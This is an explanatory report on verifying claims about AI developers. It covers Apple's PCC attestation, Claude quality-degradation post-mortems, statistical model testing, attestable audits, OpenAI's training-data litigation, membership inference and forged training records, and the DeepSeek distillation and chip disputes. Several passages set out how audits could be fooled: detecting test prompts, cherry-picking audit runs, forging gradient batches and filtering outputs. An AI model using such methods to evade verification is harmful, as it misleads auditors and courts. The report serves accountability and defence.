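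An accused developer can make cheating harder by giving other parties some control over the hardware. Apple says it photographs the components of each PCC server in high resolution before sealing it and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from another company monitors the process. However, Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and signs the software, so a sceptic checking how Apple runs the servers must still trust Apple to have made them honestly.

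In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the partners keep a permanent ledger of the machines involved. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, security systems from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software. The second system matters because DDRop broke Intel's attestation three months later. Apple also says it does not rely on such processor features alone. To cheat, Apple would now need Google's help or undetected access to Google's buildings, although Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer and promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

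### Complaints that Claude had got worse

Users of AI models often suspect that the company has secretly replaced a good model with a cheaper one. In August and September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude had become worse at programming and other tasks. Some believed that Anthropic was weakening it to save computing power when demand was high.

In a post-mortem published in September, Anthropic said that it never reduced the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed three overlapping faults for the drop in quality.

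The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, their later messages were likely to go there too, which helps explain why some users were furious while others noticed nothing.

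The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers from 25 August, occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. The third, an error in the compiler for some of Anthropic's chips, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

Users with saved conversations from late August could check part of the account by looking for stray Thai characters and seeing whether the dates matched. But only Anthropic had the routing records behind the figures of 0.8% and 16%, and only it could tell whether it had also reduced quality on purpose. Anthropic's account was more believable because it admitted embarrassing mistakes, but that did not make it verifiable. The company also said that its privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. PCC's rules are stricter, so a company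 that adopted them would find this kind of fault even harder to trace.

Similar complaints spread in early 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, analysed almost 7,000 of her team's sessions and argued that Claude had begun to think less and to read less code before editing it. In April Anthropic published a second post-mortem, which described three changes. On 4 March the company had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. From 26 March a bug made the tool repeatedly discard Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced performance by 3% on one evaluation it ran later. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April, and said that the underlying models available to software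 developers had not been affected.

The complaints were therefore partly right. Anthropic had deliberately made a change that reduced the quality of some answers, although it said the purpose was speed. Outsiders could also investigate the changes more easily than the server faults of 2025, because Claude Code runs on the customer's computer. A capable user could record the settings and instructions that the program sent to Anthropic and compare versions. But Laurenzo dated the decline to February, and if she was right, these changes cannot explain all of it.

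### Testing a model from outside

A user who cannot inspect the server can compare its answers with those of a model whose identity is known. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the user has to collect many answers from each source and test whether they could plausibly have come from the same model.

Suppose a tester asks a trusted copy of a model to pick heads or tails 100 times, and it picks heads 60 times. The online service, given the same prompt 100 times, picks heads 40 times. The tester needs a single number for the distance between the two samples. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the samples. In its squared form:

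distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Two answers drawn at random from the trusted sample match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and so do two drawn from the service. An answer from the trusted sample matches one from the service with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The distance is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

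To find out whether 0.08 is large, the tester pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and calculates the distance between the groups, then repeats this thousands of times. Any distance found this way is due to chance. Only about 3% of the splits give a distance of 0.05 or more, so the tester could set the threshold there and accept a 3% risk of a false alarm. Fewer than 1% reach 0.08, so the tester can conclude that the service's answers probably do not come from the same distribution as the trusted copy's.

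Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University published a test of this kind in 2024. They used longer answers and scored similarity by counting the positions at which two texts had the same character. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Customers of those 11 services were not getting exactly the published model, though this doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have changed a setting or made a mistake.

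Claude is harder to test because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Outsiders can compare Claude's answers today with answers they saved last month, which could reveal a change but not its cause. They can also compare Anthropic's service with the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google sell, although a fault might affect all three.

Small or occasional changes are also difficult to detect. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, it could have changed the frequency of any particular answer by at most 0.8 percentage points. For an answer that normally appears half the time, a tester would need about 60,000 responses in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. Stray Thai characters are much easier to notice because they almost never appear in normal English answers. The routing error also tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so a tester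 with one account could have collected thousands of normal answers while other customers received bad ones.

A dishonest company could also detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, and send the test prompts to the full model. Testers can make this harder by asking ordinary-looking questions from many accounts, but they cannot rule it out from the answers alone.

### Attestable audits

Attestation could connect a user's conversation to a known model if the measurement included the model's weights and settings as well as the program that runs them. A company could then publish the fingerprint of the version it had promised, and the user's device could reject any other. This check would have exposed a secret switch to a smaller model, but it would not have prevented the compiler fault of 2025, because a server running faulty software can still produce a valid attestation.

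Someone also has to test how the model behaves. In an attestable audit, this test runs inside a trusted execution environment. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed the method in 2025 and built a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama model.

The developer encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts the test questions so that only the protected environment can read them. Each side checks the environment's attestation before handing over its key. The environment fingerprints the weights and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement containing both fingerprints and the score. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train the model to pass the test because the questions are hidden from it. A customer can later compare the weights' fingerprint in the statement with the one from the server that answers their requests.

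Bicakci applies the same idea to individual decisions. If a public agency used AI to help assess grant applications, the system would issue a signed record linking each application to the model, the scoring rules and the result. A rejected applicant could have an appeal board confirm that the agency had used the declared model on the unaltered application. Bicakci stresses that this would not show the decision was fair.

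Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle provide the same assurance without trusted hardware, but Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights. *PAL\*M*, a 2026 proposal for attesting properties of large models, relies on Intel and Nvidia hardware and does not cover physical attacks.

A developer could also run the audit on twenty slightly different versions of a model, then publish the best score and release that version. The score would be genuine but misleadingly high, since some versions do better by luck. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the environment to record every run in a public log before anyone sees the result.

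The two sides also have to agree on where to run the test. A developer that owns the machine could use an attack like DDRop to forge the result, and an auditor that owns it could use a similar attack to steal the weights. They would do better to use a machine in a third company's data centre, with people from both sides watching it during the test.

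## LinkedIn and OpenAI: showing that data was not used for training

In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had shared users' private messages with other companies to train AI models. He dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn had shown his lawyers evidence that it had not used the messages. The New York Times sued OpenAI over training data in December 2023. Lawyers for the newspaper and its co-plaintiffs have searched OpenAI's datasets and obtained millions of users' ChatGPT conversations, but the two sides still disagree about what the evidence shows.

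### LinkedIn's private evidence

According to the complaint, in August 2024 LinkedIn introduced a privacy setting that automatically opted users in to sharing their data. It updated its privacy policy in September and said that opting out would not affect training already done. Alessandro De La Torre, who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service, argued that the update showed LinkedIn had shared Premium customers' messages without permission. Fordham's *LinkedIn Accused of Using Private Messages to Train AI Models* lists his claims, including breach of contract and a violation of the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. Under that law he sought $1,000 per person on behalf of millions of customers, so LinkedIn could have owed billions of dollars.

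De La Torre withdrew the suit on 30 January "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again (Insurance Journal (2025)). His lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, still criticised LinkedIn for telling users about its AI training so late, but said users could "take comfort" that the company "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages" (PYMNTS, *LinkedIn AI Training Data Lawsuit Dismissed*). A LinkedIn lawyer wrote, "We never did that." Neither lawyer said what the evidence was.

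Outsiders therefore had to rely on Wade-Scott's judgement, and they had some reason to trust it. His firm stood to earn a large fee if the case succeeded, and he would have looked foolish if LinkedIn had deceived him. His statement was stronger evidence than LinkedIn's own denial for the same reason that the Pentagon's failure to find an Anthropic login was stronger evidence than Anthropic's.

The allegation was also unusually easy to answer. LinkedIn stores its users' messages in its own systems, and they aren't normally available on public websites. If LinkedIn had records of every source of training data and every program with access to the message store, a few engineers could probably have explained those records in an afternoon. The complaint contained no leaked message or suspicious AI answer that LinkedIn would have had to account for.

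Still, nine days is too short for a thorough audit of a company that size, so Wade-Scott probably relied on material LinkedIn had selected. He also vouched only for the private messages, not for anything else users had posted.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

OpenAI says that it trains on publicly available data and that US copyright law permits this as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. It does not claim that it avoided journalism. The newspapers wanted to establish how many of their articles OpenAI had used and how often ChatGPT repeated them. In January 2024 OpenAI had called such repetition "a rare bug".

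The most detailed account of the inspection comes from the plaintiffs: the Times, the Daily News and several other publishers. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing their search for evidence. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they say that the Times requested a list of every item in the training datasets in February 2024, and that OpenAI offered an inspection instead. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching the data, and proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the newspapers' experts would work on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

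The same month, OpenAI and a group of authors who were suing it in California, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, agreed on rules for inspecting its training data. According to the Hollywood Reporter, inspectors had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave their phones and computers outside, and the machine with the data had no internet connection. Inspectors could take notes but could not copy any training data into them. These rules protect the dataset, which is valuable to competitors and contains other people's work, but they also mean that an inspector who finds a copied book can only describe it in the notes.

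The newspapers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of their inspection, and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. *OpenAI Accidentally Deletes Data in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by 14 November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one of the machines.

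In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI instead blames a change of setup that the Times had requested. OpenAI says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the newspaper should not have used for storage. It maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only needed to run its searches again. Even on this account, the accusers had to keep their work on a machine that OpenAI controlled, and lost some of it.

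The newspapers later came to believe the sandbox had been unnecessary. In April 2026 they questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public version of their motion, but they say he revealed that OpenAI had already built tools to search the training data for their articles. The tools were part of Project Giraffe, an internal study of how often OpenAI's models reproduced text. OpenAI responded in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history", and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on sharing evidence (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)).

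If the tools existed, OpenAI could have run the searches itself, and the newspapers could have checked its work by asking it to search for some articles they already knew were in the data. If the search missed those articles, it would have been poor evidence that others were absent.

### Twenty million conversations

The second inspection concerned ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' questions and ChatGPT's answers. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI objected that it was already keeping billions of conversations and had deleted others only under its usual practices, which it had explained to the newspapers' lawyers over 14 months earlier. The two sides agreed in October to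 end the continuing obligation, with some exceptions (Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025)).

OpenAI and the newspapers also argued about how many conversations the newspapers could read. OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The newspapers say they asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million because OpenAI exaggerated how hard a larger one would be to produce. OpenAI then resisted handing over the 20 million, but Wang ordered their release on 7 November 2025. OpenAI (2025) appealed, arguing that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the newspapers' claims. A second judge upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

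OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December, after an AI tool had removed names and other details in more than 19 billion places, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

OpenAI's figure of 99.99% does not establish how often ChatGPT repeated articles. If it is right, up to 2,000 of the 20 million conversations could still be relevant. Even if the newspapers had found no copied articles, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3 in 20 million, or 1,500 cases in every 10 billion conversations. OpenAI could then fairly have said that copying was rare, but not that it never happened.

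That calculation also assumes a random sample. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had deleted about 5% of the selected conversations by the time it produced the sample, and it replaced them. It replaced another 731,402 conversations because of a processing error. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete those conversations, the replacements would make copying look rarer than it was. The News Plaintiffs also say that the deletions and replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

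The dates of the logs matter too, because OpenAI at some point installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Later conversations therefore reveal little about what its models had memorised. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The newspapers say OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations, with personal details removed, by June 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI replied that this set had been available on the inspection machine for over a year.

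The newspapers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work substantially and systematically. US rules allow a judge to presume that lost evidence was unfavourable if a party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. OpenAI denies any misconduct, but missing records are a serious risk for any accused developer because they can count against it. The need to keep records also conflicts with the privacy that Apple promises, since a company that deletes every conversation as soon as it has answered has no logs to use in its defence.

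Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the case was still undecided on 2 November. The publishers, who say OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle the main issues without a trial. The US government has sided with OpenAI on fair use. If the court agrees, OpenAI could win even though it copied the articles.

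### The actress behind "Sky"

OpenAI found it easier to answer an accusation about a voice. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson said that "Sky", one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded eerily like hers. She had turned down a request from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to voice the product. Many people suspected that the company had copied her voice, partly because Altman had posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI.

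OpenAI said it had used another actress, and it let the Washington Post examine some of the evidence. The newspaper reported that documents, recordings and the actress's agent indicated that OpenAI had hired her months before Altman first approached Johansson. The casting call did not specify a voice like Johansson's, and the actress's natural voice in her audition recordings sounded identical to Sky.

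OpenAI could show where the Sky voice had come from, so it did not have to search its data for traces of Johansson. The voice came entirely from one actress, with a contract and dated recordings. These records could not show why OpenAI had liked that particular voice, and the company had already withdrawn Sky. A language model has no comparable single source, since its training data may come from millions of websites.

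### When a search finds nothing

Investigators can prove that a developer used an article by finding it in a dataset and showing that the developer trained on that dataset. Proving that the developer did not use the article is harder, because the dataset searched must be complete and must be the one that the developer actually used, and the search must be able to recognise every form in which the article might appear.

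Searching the data for the newspaper's web address misses articles that other sites have reprinted. A better search looks for overlapping runs of, say, ten words from the article. This catches most copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Whether missing these matters depends on the accusation. An author who complains about copied sentences may not care about a loose summary, but a patient whose medical history has leaked will care about the facts in any wording.

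Searching a sample is a poor substitute for searching all the data. If an article appears once in the data, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of containing it. If the developer used 1,000 articles from the same newspaper, the sample has about a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. A small sample can refute an accusation of wholesale copying, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a single article was used.

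Developers also delete data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, partly on two collections called Books1 and Books2. Its lawyers later said that it stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because nobody was using them. That may well be true, and the deletion happened before the authors sued. But if an author now suspects that Books2 contained her novel, OpenAI can no longer search the collection to show her that it did not. The authors were planning a separate complaint about OpenAI's destruction of book data, according to the newspapers' motion.

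A developer may never have had some of the relevant data. Many companies start with another company's open-weight model and train it further, or train a new model on an existing model's answers (distillation). In both cases the new model can absorb material from the older model's training data, even though the developer's own files won't contain the original text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic proof for the additional training, but this kind of proof doesn't show what data the original model was trained on.

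Finally, a dishonest developer could remove the disputed works before showing inspectors the data. A hash commitment made when training began would expose the change, but the developer would still have to prove that the finished weights came from that dataset.

### Testing the model for traces

Outsiders who cannot see the training data sometimes test the model instead. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed that it could work on commercial services from Google and Amazon that trained models for customers. They trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differed between records it had been trained on and records it had not. One of their datasets came from hospital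 discharges, where learning that someone's record was included would itself reveal something private.

For language models, a common version of the test measures loss, or how badly the model predicts each next word of the text. A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on, so the investigator sets a threshold and treats a loss below it as a sign of training.

A model may also predict a text well because the text is full of clichés or resembles something else in the training data. To use the test as evidence, an accuser has to know its false positive rate, which is how often it gives a positive result when the developer did not use the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. That would require retraining the model without the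 disputed text, probably many times, and comparing the results. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the training program, and each attempt would be extremely expensive.

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by testing the model on texts it cannot have trained on, such as articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention new events and people, so the model may predict them less accurately than older ones whether or not it trained on the older ones. An accuser can reduce this problem by comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff. This works only for articles from that period, and developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate.

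Another proposal is to test whether a model is more familiar with a published text than with drafts the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues give an imaginary example in which this test would wrongly implicate a developer. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every Harry Potter book from its data but kept Wikipedia. Its model would still be more familiar with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because thousands of other pages discuss Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot that can summarise a novel may never have been trained on it, although some authors have used such summaries as evidence in court.

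Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often mistake records that closely resemble a training example for the example itself. An accused developer could discredit the accuser's test by showing a judge that it also flags similar records that were not in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text. For one of them, the publisher must hide a random string, known as a canary, in each article in advance. Suppose the string is a nine-digit number, so there are *N* = 10⁹ possibilities. The investigator ranks all of them by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article and the number affected nothing else in its data, the true number has a chance of at most *k*/*N* of ranking among the first *k*. It would therefore rank in the top 1,000 by luck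 at most one time in a million. A publisher can also watermark its text by slightly favouring words from a secret list, then look for the same preference in the model's output.

The third method is to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage. The Times did this in its complaint, and OpenAI accused it of manipulating prompts. That is a reasonable objection to treating the examples as normal use of ChatGPT, but a weak one to treating them as evidence of training, as long as the prompts didn't contain the passage and the model wasn't reading it from the web.

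### Why a low score does not clear the developer

All three methods can help an accuser prove that a developer used a text, but they are much worse at helping an accused developer prove that it did not. A developer may train a model on an article once, among trillions of other words, without leaving a measurable trace in the model. Zhang and colleagues report that current membership tests are largely ineffective once researchers remove misleading differences, such as in publication date, between the texts they compare.

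Suppose a test flags 8% of the texts a model trained on and 5% of the texts it didn't train on. If we initially think there is a 50% chance that the developer used an article, and the test doesn't flag it, the probability that the developer didn't use it rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.92), or about 51%. A negative result from this test is therefore almost no evidence that the developer didn't use the article.

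A developer can also hide traces from outside testers. A filter like OpenAI's blocks copied passages before the user sees them but leaves the weights unchanged. White-box access would let an investigator bypass the filter, but even then, the model might have been trained on the text without memorising it.

A negative result from a canary test would be more useful if researchers had first shown that models trained on canaries nearly always rank them highly. But a developer's cleaning program might delete the hidden string and keep the article, and canaries can't show whether a model was trained on text that publishers put online before they started adding them.

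### Forged training records

A developer might instead offer a complete record of its training. Models learn in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of *b* examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

*θₜ*₊₁ = *θₜ* − (*η*/*b*) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g_b*)

Here *θₜ* is the weights before the step, *η* sets the size of the change, and *gᵢ* is the gradient of example *i*, the direction in which that example pushes the weights. If the developer saves every batch and the weights after each step, an investigator can repeat the calculations and check that they produce the final model.

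The weakness is that different examples can produce the same average, just as 3 and 5 have the same average as 1 and 7. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a developer could exploit this by replacing each batch in the record that contains the disputed example with one that doesn't but changes the weights in almost the same way. The researchers produced such records for small image-recognition models, and could do so for any training example. An investigator who allowed for small calculation errors would accept the forged record as evidence that the developer had never used the example.

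In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues had drawn a more general conclusion from the same weakness. If training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights alone which was done. They were discussing developers who claim to have removed a person's data from a model, but the argument applies equally to a developer who claims never to have used it. In both cases, the evidence has to come from the training process.

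Later researchers found forgery harder than this suggested. In 2023 Teodora Baluta and colleagues proved that, under conditions they could check, no other batch could produce exactly the same weights. The conditions held at every step they sampled, including steps that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. The two results differ because the earlier work accepted approximate matches. Baluta and colleagues also found that small mismatches grew into noticeable differences as training continued. In 2024 Mohamed Suliman and colleagues reported that existing forgeries left errors large enough for a careful investigator to detect.

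An investigator can therefore catch these forgeries by allowing only as much error as the chips' rounding would cause. This is practical for a small model on a known chip, but not for a frontier model, for the same reasons that a reproducible build of a frontier model is impractical. A developer could make forgery harder by publishing fingerprints of its batches during training, because it would then have to choose any false batches before knowing which authors would sue. Investigators could later repeat a few randomly chosen steps, which is the idea behind verified training transcripts.

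## DeepSeek: showing how a model was trained and on which chips

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the usual price. Within days OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models (distillation), which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing models. American officials later claimed that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that US law bars from export to China. To clear itself, DeepSeek would have to show that it trained its models without rivals' outputs or forbidden chips. Anyone can download the weights, but they contain no record of the data or chips used in training.

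### The distillation claims

American developers can see who sends requests to their models, so most of their evidence comes from account records. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts for more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of doing so for more than 3.4 million. Anthropic said it had identified particular DeepSeek researchers from details of the requests.

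On 30 September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to extract its models' private reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for that attribution and declined to say more "for security reasons".

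The US government made a broader accusation the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies. It described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said they hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations". It also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

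The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly copied, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek can't have used either to train the version of R1 it released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it shows how useful it is to an accused company when the accuser gives specific dates.

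Moonshot's defenders also relied on dates. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, before a government order took it off the market until July. Moonshot could also have trained most of K3 earlier and used Fable's answers only in the last stage, which can take only days.

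The most recent allegation concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. On 28 October The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used it to train their latest models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), the report cited people with direct knowledge and named DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The six weeks between the releases of Astra and V4.1-Flash 1017 are enough time to fine-tune an existing model on Astra's answers. OpenAI's account of the July campaign can't support this allegation, because Astra was not yet available. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) noted that nobody had published technical evidence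 for the allegation. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by 29 October, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also said that V3, the model on which it had built R1, was trained on ordinary web pages. It said some of these pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included such text on purpose.

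The dispute therefore covers several claims that need different evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic can show from their own logs that someone collected their models' answers, and perhaps who it was. Only DeepSeek has records of whether it then trained on those answers and how much they helped. Whether distillation is theft is also disputed, since several of the experts Shen cites point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

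### The chip claims

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, and sold it legally until the US tightened its export controls in October 2023. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. Neither official published evidence.

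The claim against Moonshot was more specific. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If Moonshot was renting computing time in someone else's data centre, an inspector could search every data centre it owned and find no evidence of this use.

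### A training transcript

A developer can best answer questions about its training with a record made at the time. This record, called a training transcript, contains the starting weights, the training code and settings, all the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. During training, the developer publishes or deposits a hash commitment to each item. A verifier can later pick a random segment between two checkpoints, load the first checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the second.

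The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *k* independent choices all miss the false ones is (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. The verifier therefore catches the developer with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If a developer has falsified 100 of 10,000 segments, *f* is 0.01. With 300 checks, *P* = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The rule of three applies again, so the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks. Re-running 300 of the 10,000 segments takes 3% of the original run's computing power, which for V3 would cost about $170,000 at DeepSeek's own prices.

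If the developer has falsified only one segment, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. This is a serious problem because distillation can take up a tiny part of a model's training. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas one of R1's fine-tuning stages used about 800,000 examples. A verifier who spread the checks evenly over all the computing would check very little of the stage where copied answers would matter most. It would be better to re-run all of the fine-tuning, which takes comparatively little computing, and sample only the rest.

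Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for each check but takes more storage. V3 has 671 billion weights. At roughly ten bytes per weight, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, one checkpoint takes up nearly 7 terabytes and 10,000 take 67 petabytes. The disks would cost a million dollars or more. Saving only 1,000 checkpoints would take a tenth of the storage, but 300 checks would then require repeating almost a third of the training.

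The verifier must also check the first and last checkpoints in the transcript. The last must match the model that the public uses, which is easy to check for DeepSeek because anyone can fingerprint its published weights. The initial weights must be random numbers generated by an agreed method, because otherwise a developer could distil a model in secret and start the transcript from there.

Rounding errors are less of an obstacle here than in repeating a whole run, because they build up over only one segment. The verifier still needs the same type of chip, and a forger can exploit whatever mismatch the verifier tolerates. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed also testing whether each checkpoint predicts the latest training text slightly better, as a model does just after training on it. If that improvement is missing, the model probably learned from something else.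 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, still lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem.

Rerunning a segment of training could indicate which generation of chip DeepSeek used, because different generations round their calculations differently. If the segment matched exactly on an H800 but not on a Blackwell chip, that would suggest DeepSeek had used the older generation. This test would not help against the allegation of June 2025, because the H800 and the H100 do arithmetic in the same way.

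### Who wrote the training text

If DeepSeek produced a complete training transcript for V4.1-Flash and every check succeeded, the verifier would know exactly which text the model had learned from, but not who or what had written it. Re-running the training would produce the same weights even if DeepSeek had labelled a paragraph by GPT-6 Astra as a contractor's work.

Software that tries to recognise AI-written text makes too many mistakes to settle this. DeepSeek's answer about V3 explains why even a perfect detector would not be enough: people post ChatGPT's answers on public websites, and a developer that collects web pages will pick them up without sending OpenAI any requests. An honest developer therefore can't claim that its data contains no text from a rival's model, only that it did not collect such text from the rival. It can then try to show where its data came from.

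The developer can show where text came from if it generated the text with its own models. It can record the model, prompt and random settings used for each example, and a verifier can rerun a sample of these generations. If the model produces the same text again, or assigns it the expected probabilities, the text almost certainly came from that model. For human work, the developer needs contracts, payment records and drafts, like the evidence OpenAI had for its Sky voice. For web pages, it can record the address and date of each download, and a verifier can compare some of the pages with public archives.

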